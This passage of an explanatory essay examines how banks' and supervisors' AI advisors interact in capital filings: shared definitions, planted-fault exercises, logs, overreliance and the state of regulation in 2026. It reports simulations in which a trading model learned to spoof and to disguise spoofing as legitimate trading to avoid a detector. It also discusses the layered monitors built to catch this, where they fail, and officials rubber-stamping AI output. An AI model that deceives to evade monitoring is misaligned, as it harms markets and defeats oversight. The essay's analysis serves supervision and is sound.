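| Regulator's module | Supervisor | The same rise at 60 of 200 banks |
| Independent audit | Outside auditor | Loan files that don't support the filing |

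Kurshan and colleagues illustrate the structure with earlier simulations of spoofing, the use of fake orders to move prices. In one, a model that generated orders learned to spoof and to disguise this as legitimate trading. Researchers then added a second model to detect spoofing, and the first could avoid detection only by trading legitimately. In another, a program given only the goal of maximising profit discovered spoofing by itself, and changes to its training significantly reduced the behaviour.

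Kurshan and colleagues would put such detectors beside each trading model. A firm-level version would look for spoofing spread across several of the firm's agents, and the regulator's version would look across firms and call in a human investigator. They simulated individual components but did not run the layers together, and the case study describes where each component might fit. Their abstract nonetheless presents the design as a demonstration that the layers can stop harmful behaviour in real time.

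Spoofing is also easier to detect than a wrongly classified loan, because researchers know what it looks like and can generate as many examples as they need to train a detector. Before anyone can train a detector for wrongly classified loans, someone has to define "secured", and if the bank trains the detector, it will learn the bank's definition. Two of the four layers belong to the bank, so the supervisor would still depend on how carefully the bank had set them up.

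The compulsory updates could also cause problems. If the regulator's module ordered 20 banks to sell 250 million euros of bonds each on the same morning, they would try to sell 5 billion euros of bonds in a market that can absorb 2 billion a day. Letting at most eight banks start each day would avoid this, but it would take three days. A mistaken or forged update would also reach every bank at once. Kurshan and colleagues worry a great deal about attackers taking over AI systems and recommend varied suppliers and independent modules as a defence, but the banks would still all depend on the same update channel.

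### What the two institutions could agree on

Reid and colleagues found that as interacting agents start to deal with outsiders, a single organisation is less and less able to put the necessary controls in place alone. The bank and the supervisor would have to work together to set up controls such as shared definitions, joint exercises and rules for settling disputes.

A shared vocabulary is the most direct way to deal with differences in meaning, and it works best if each definition comes with examples. The supervisor could publish a set of imaginary loans with the correct class for each, and require every bank to run its advisor on them before filing. If a bank's advisor and the supervisor disagree on 4% of the kinds of loans that exist, 20 random examples have a 56% chance of including at least one disagreement, and 100 have a 98% chance. Suppliers would soon train their models on the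 published examples, so the supervisor would have to write new ones regularly.

A precise definition also moves the argument from what a term means to whether the facts meet the definition. Once "secured" means that collateral covers the whole loan, a bank with a 100,000-euro loan and a house valued at 98,000 euros has a reason to ask for a second valuation.

A joint exercise could measure something nobody has yet measured, which is how often a bank's advisor and its supervisor's miss the same faults. Suppose testers plant 1,000 faults in artificial filings. Each advisor misses 100 of them, and 60 of these are the same. Rearranging the earlier formula gives the correlation between their misses:

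r = (0.06 − 0.1²) / (0.1 × 0.9) ≈ 0.56

With 1,000 planted faults, the true value is probably between about 0.4 and 0.7, but with 100 the range would be too wide to be very useful. The exercise could also understate the problem, because it would include only faults that somebody had thought of.

An independent auditor could run copies of both advisors and divide the results between the two institutions, so that the bank doesn't learn the supervisor's blind spots. The bank would learn which definitions its advisor applied differently, and only the supervisor would learn which faults went undetected. Both would have to trust the auditor with a working copy of their advisor, which the supervisor may be especially reluctant to do.

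Rules for disputes have to settle what happens while a dispute is going on. If the supervisor demands 8 million euros of extra capital and that capital costs the bank 5% a year more than borrowing, a six-month delay saves the bank 200,000 euros. An advisor that can draft objections for almost nothing makes delay attractive. If the bank has to hold the extra capital until the dispute is over, delay costs it money instead, and it will object only when it expects to win. That is unfair to a bank that turns out to be right, so the rules might compensate it. Someone other than the supervisor also has to decide the dispute, usually an appeal body or a court.

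These agreements assume some good faith. Reid and colleagues deliberately exclude cases in which a human principal breaks the agreed rules, but a large part of a supervisor's job is catching institutions that break the rules. Shared definitions and exercises would mostly help with honest misunderstandings.

### Identifiers, logs and records of conduct

The Legal 500 reports that the FCA plans to work with industry, other regulators and AI companies on a framework for agents in finance. The framework will cover an agent's identity, the authority its principal has given it, who is accountable for it and how it carries out transactions.

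For a capital filing, an identifier could be a few lines on the form listing the bank, the responsible officer, the foundation model and its version, and a fingerprint of the advisor's instructions. The fingerprint is a short code that a program calculates from the text, and altering a single word changes the code completely. The supervisor couldn't read the instructions from the code. But if the shortfall came to light two years later and the bank handed over its instructions, investigators could recalculate the code to check whether the bank had used those instructions for the filing.

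The model version would be useful even sooner. The supervisor could have used it to identify the 60 banks whose advisors began to count partial collateral after a supplier's update. This takes little effort and requires no access to the banks' systems. But the version wouldn't reveal changes that the banks made themselves, or show why an advisor chose a class.

Logs would also help, despite the obstacles to tracing already described. US examiners now have a framework that includes keeping enough records to reconstruct significant AI actions, according to National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework*. The two institutions' logs would be far more useful if both used the filing's identifier as their reference number.

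A durable record of conduct would go further by linking past failures to the system that caused them. According to The Legal 500, the FCA is taking a step towards this by bringing serious AI failures and near misses under the existing rules on reporting major incidents. If one bank reported that its advisor had nearly filed partly covered loans as secured, the supervisor could warn every other bank that uses the same model.

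The difficulty is deciding whether to keep the record by agent, model version or bank. If it is kept by agent, a bank can retire an agent with a bad record and register a new one that does the same job. If it is kept by model version, the record restarts with every update, even when the fault remains. Keeping it by bank avoids both problems, but the supervisor would learn little about which of the bank's many advisors to distrust. The supervisor would probably need all three records and a way to search across them. It would also have to avoid punishing banks for reporting near-misses, since otherwise the banks that report least would have the best records.

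### Who checks the supervisor's advisor?

FinTech Global's *Regulators' AI tools face the accountability test* lists four questions that, it argues, no jurisdiction has answered: who reviews a supervisor's models, what remedy exists when they are wrong, what happens when they inherit bias from past enforcement, and who is liable for the harm. These are good questions, although the article relays the views of Sherlocq, a company whose tools track regulatory changes for firms and which therefore has a commercial interest in firms' worries about regulators.

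An advisor can easily inherit bias by accident. Suppose a supervisor has inspected 90 large banks and 10 small ones, and 10% of each group had serious faults. Its records contain nine faults at large banks and one at a small bank. An advisor trained to look where most faults have turned up will recommend sending nine out of ten inspectors to large banks again, although small banks are just as likely to have faults. Calculating the rate of faults per inspection corrects this on average. But with only ten inspections, there is a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of finding no faults in the small banks. The advisor might then recommend never inspecting a small bank, and the supervisor would get no new evidence to correct the mistake.

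The FCA and three other British regulators compare experience through a voluntary body, the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF). In June, DRCF (2026) published what they had learned from adopting generative AI in their own work. These exchanges spread good practice, but members cannot overrule one another. A national audit office or the independent auditors in Kurshan and colleagues' scheme could test the supervisor's advisor on planted faults and on a sample of the filings that nobody opened. They would need a mandate that covers the supervisor as well as the banks, and access to the confidential criteria for inspections.

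Mistakes are easiest to remedy when the supervisor acts against a bank, because the bank gets a letter and can appeal. But the appeal is worth little if the supervisor can say only that its advisor gave the bank a high score, so an official should be able to defend the decision from the filing and the loan files alone. When the advisor wrongly passes over a bank, no letter is sent and there is nothing to appeal. The supervisor could, however, regularly publish how often its advisor misses planted faults, without revealing what kind they were, so that a parliament could at least ask about the misses.

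### When the trusted system becomes the decision-maker

In VoxEU's *Artificial intelligence and financial stability*, Danielsson predicted that authorities' use of AI would "probably grow by stealth", even where they preferred to be prudent. This fits the earlier warning that AI could become a shadow decision-maker. For example, a supervisor might first have its advisor summarise filings, then let it rank them. If the ranking proved reliable, officials would read fewer of the low-ranked filings, and new staff would never learn to rank filings by hand. After a few years, officials could still reject the ranking but would have no other ranking to use.

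An advisor's good record can mislead officials into relying on it too much. If it handles 1,000 filings without a serious error, its rate of serious errors on similar filings is probably below about 0.3%, but that is very weak evidence of how it would perform in a financial crisis. In *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations*, Danielsson and Uthemann expect people to keep their advantage over AI in extreme stress, because crises are rare and mostly unlike one another, so AI has little to learn from. An advisor that officials came to trust in quiet years could therefore fail when they most need it.

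The DRCF's foresight paper of March 2026 addresses the same problem in firms. According to Mondaq's *The DRCF's Quiet Warning To Businesses On Agentic AI*, the paper calls for auditable records and for human involvement that goes beyond rubber-stamping where a decision has legal or other significant consequences. The DRCF paper does not represent the regulators' policy, and it leaves open how anyone could tell real involvement from rubber-stamping.

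The number of times officials overrule the advisor is a poor measure of how well they check its work. If eight of every 100 recommendations are wrong, an official who overrules ten of the 100 at random looks independent, but on average corrects 0.8 errors and introduces 9.2 new ones, which roughly doubles the error rate. A better measure is the share of deliberately planted errors that officials catch. If the supervisor slips 20 wrong recommendations into an official's work over a year and the official catches two, the review removes only about a tenth of the advisor's errors.

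To catch more, the official needs to form a view before seeing the recommendation, at least on a sample of cases. The official also needs the underlying documents and enough time to read them. If a proper review of one filing takes two days, an official with 220 working days a year can review 110. A supervisor with one official and 200 filings a year therefore has to admit that some of its decisions are automated.

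Officials need independence from the advisor as much as they need time. If they are blamed for wrongly overruling it but not for wrongly following it, following it is the safe choice. A supervisor could hold them equally responsible for both mistakes, and have a team process some filings without the advisor every year so that staff keep the skill. These measures use up much of the time the advisor saves, so an institution under pressure to cut costs will be tempted to drop them first.

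### Unequal resources

All of this requires supervisors to hire people whom banks also want. According to VoxEU, Bloomberg put the median salary of data and AI specialists at US banks in 2022 at $901,000, about what the highest-paid central bank governors earn. JP Morgan says it spends more than $1 billion a year on AI, according to Danielsson and Uthemann's *Taking advantage of AI*. Most of that money presumably goes on things other than dealing with supervisors, so the figures exaggerate the imbalance, but a bank can reassign its specialists more easily than a supervisor can recruit them.

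Danielsson and Uthemann see several ways to narrow the gap. Suppliers have already paid for the most expensive training, so an authority can adapt an existing model at a manageable cost. But using a commercial system, especially a foreign one, risks leaking confidential data. Building a private system can cost hundreds of millions of dollars or more, and they consider this close to impossible for most authorities. They suggest in the Systemic Risk Centre article that an authority work with suppliers in its own jurisdiction. Few countries have a leading AI company, and in those that do, the banks are likely to be its customers too.

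Danielsson and Uthemann also suggest that authorities in different countries train a shared model through federated learning. Each authority trains a copy on its own data and shares only the model's numerical weights, so confidential filings stay with the authority that holds them. They think it is practically impossible to recover the data from the weights. This seems too confident, because researchers have reconstructed training examples from shared model updates in experiments. Adding random noise to the updates gives more protection but usually makes the model less accurate. The authorities' advisors would also share the model's weaknesses, so a bank that found a way to evade one advisor could use it in every participating country.

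Whatever their budget, supervisors can make banks do some of the work. A bank can pay for the test on 100 imaginary loans, for example, and the supervisor need only check the results. Supervisors need the authority to require this, and British officials have taken different positions on whether they need more of it. Sheldon Mills told the Financial Times in July that the FCA would need greater powers to keep up with AI, as PYMNTS reported, but in October the FCA's chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, told Parliament's Treasury Committee that the priority was to use its existing powers fully. In the United States, Senator Elizabeth Warren has urged regulators to rescind changes that limit examiners' enforcement powers, according to FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow*.

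### What the law requires in December 2026

The European Union's AI Act places its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems, but most of those duties do not apply yet. An amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed the duties for stand-alone systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, 2026). National Law Review lists credit assessment and law enforcement among the affected uses. Certain high-risk systems used by public authorities have until August 2030, according to a timeline from FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation.

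Even then, the Act may not cover the advisors in the example. Its preamble says that AI systems used under EU law to calculate banks' capital requirements should not count as high-risk. The strict duties would probably apply to the bank's advisor only if it also judged whether individual people could repay their loans. The Act therefore gives a mortgage applicant more protection than it gives the supervisor who has to rely on the bank's capital filing.

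In Britain, the DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), a joint statement by its four member regulators on 30 October, explains how existing law applies to personal AI agents, which act for consumers, for example by shopping or moving money. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Regulators Looking At Agentic Commerce* (2026) adds that businesses should consider how consumers give an agent permission to act and who is responsible if something goes wrong. None of this concerns an agent that works for a regulator.

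The FCA's guidance of 24 November is closer to the example. Firms and their senior managers remain responsible for compliance even when another company supplies the AI. The FCA expects them to show that they understand how much autonomy their systems have and can manage the risks "in real time and in stress situations" (quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Address AI Agent Risks or Face Action, FCA Warns Financial Firms*). According to The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms*, firms should also work out how to tell when a customer is using an agent and what that agent may do. The guidance is about customers' agents, but a bank would want to know the same about an agent sent by its supervisor.

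US regulators revised their guidance on model risk, meaning the risk of losses from faulty or misused models, in April. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the agency that supervises national banks, announces that the new version replaces the guidance of 2011 and leaves out generative and agentic AI, because they are new and changing quickly. A bank that ignores the guidance will not face supervisory criticism for doing so. The three agencies behind it planned to ask for information on banks' use of AI. (Kurshan and colleagues had designed their four layers to fit the 2011 guidance, so part of that argument now needs updating.)

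The OCC partly filled the gap on 4 November with a framework for examiners, which uses the official term "Super Intelligence" for AI. Its topics include human control, suppliers, auditability and independent challenge (OCC, 2026). It creates no new requirements and, according to Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026), mostly describes what a bank "may" or "could" do. An examiner can use it to ask the bank how its advisor classifies loans, but it gives the bank no equivalent way to ask about the supervisor's advisor.

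Nearly all of these measures deal with one institution's use of AI or its treatment of consumers. The table lists what could go wrong in the example alongside the duties the measures create.

| What goes wrong | Who has to act under these measures |
|---|---|
| The bank's advisor misclassifies loans | The bank, which answers for its filing |
| The two advisors give "secured" different meanings | Nobody has to compare them |
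| A supplier's update changes both advisors at once | The bank has to manage its own supplier, but nobody has to look at both advisors |
| The supervisor's advisor passes over a faulty filing | The supervisor, under its general public duties |
| Twenty sound plans fail together | No one bank, since each plan passes |

Other laws fill some of these gaps. For instance, central banks have general duties to protect financial stability, and courts can review a supervisor's decisions. But those duties don't require anyone to test the two advisors together.

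A supervisor that already sets the form on which banks report could start on the second and third rows without waiting for legislation. It could add a field for the model version and attach 100 example loans to the definition of "secured". It could also record which version of its own advisor read each filing, so that an investigator could later tell whether both advisors had changed in the same week.
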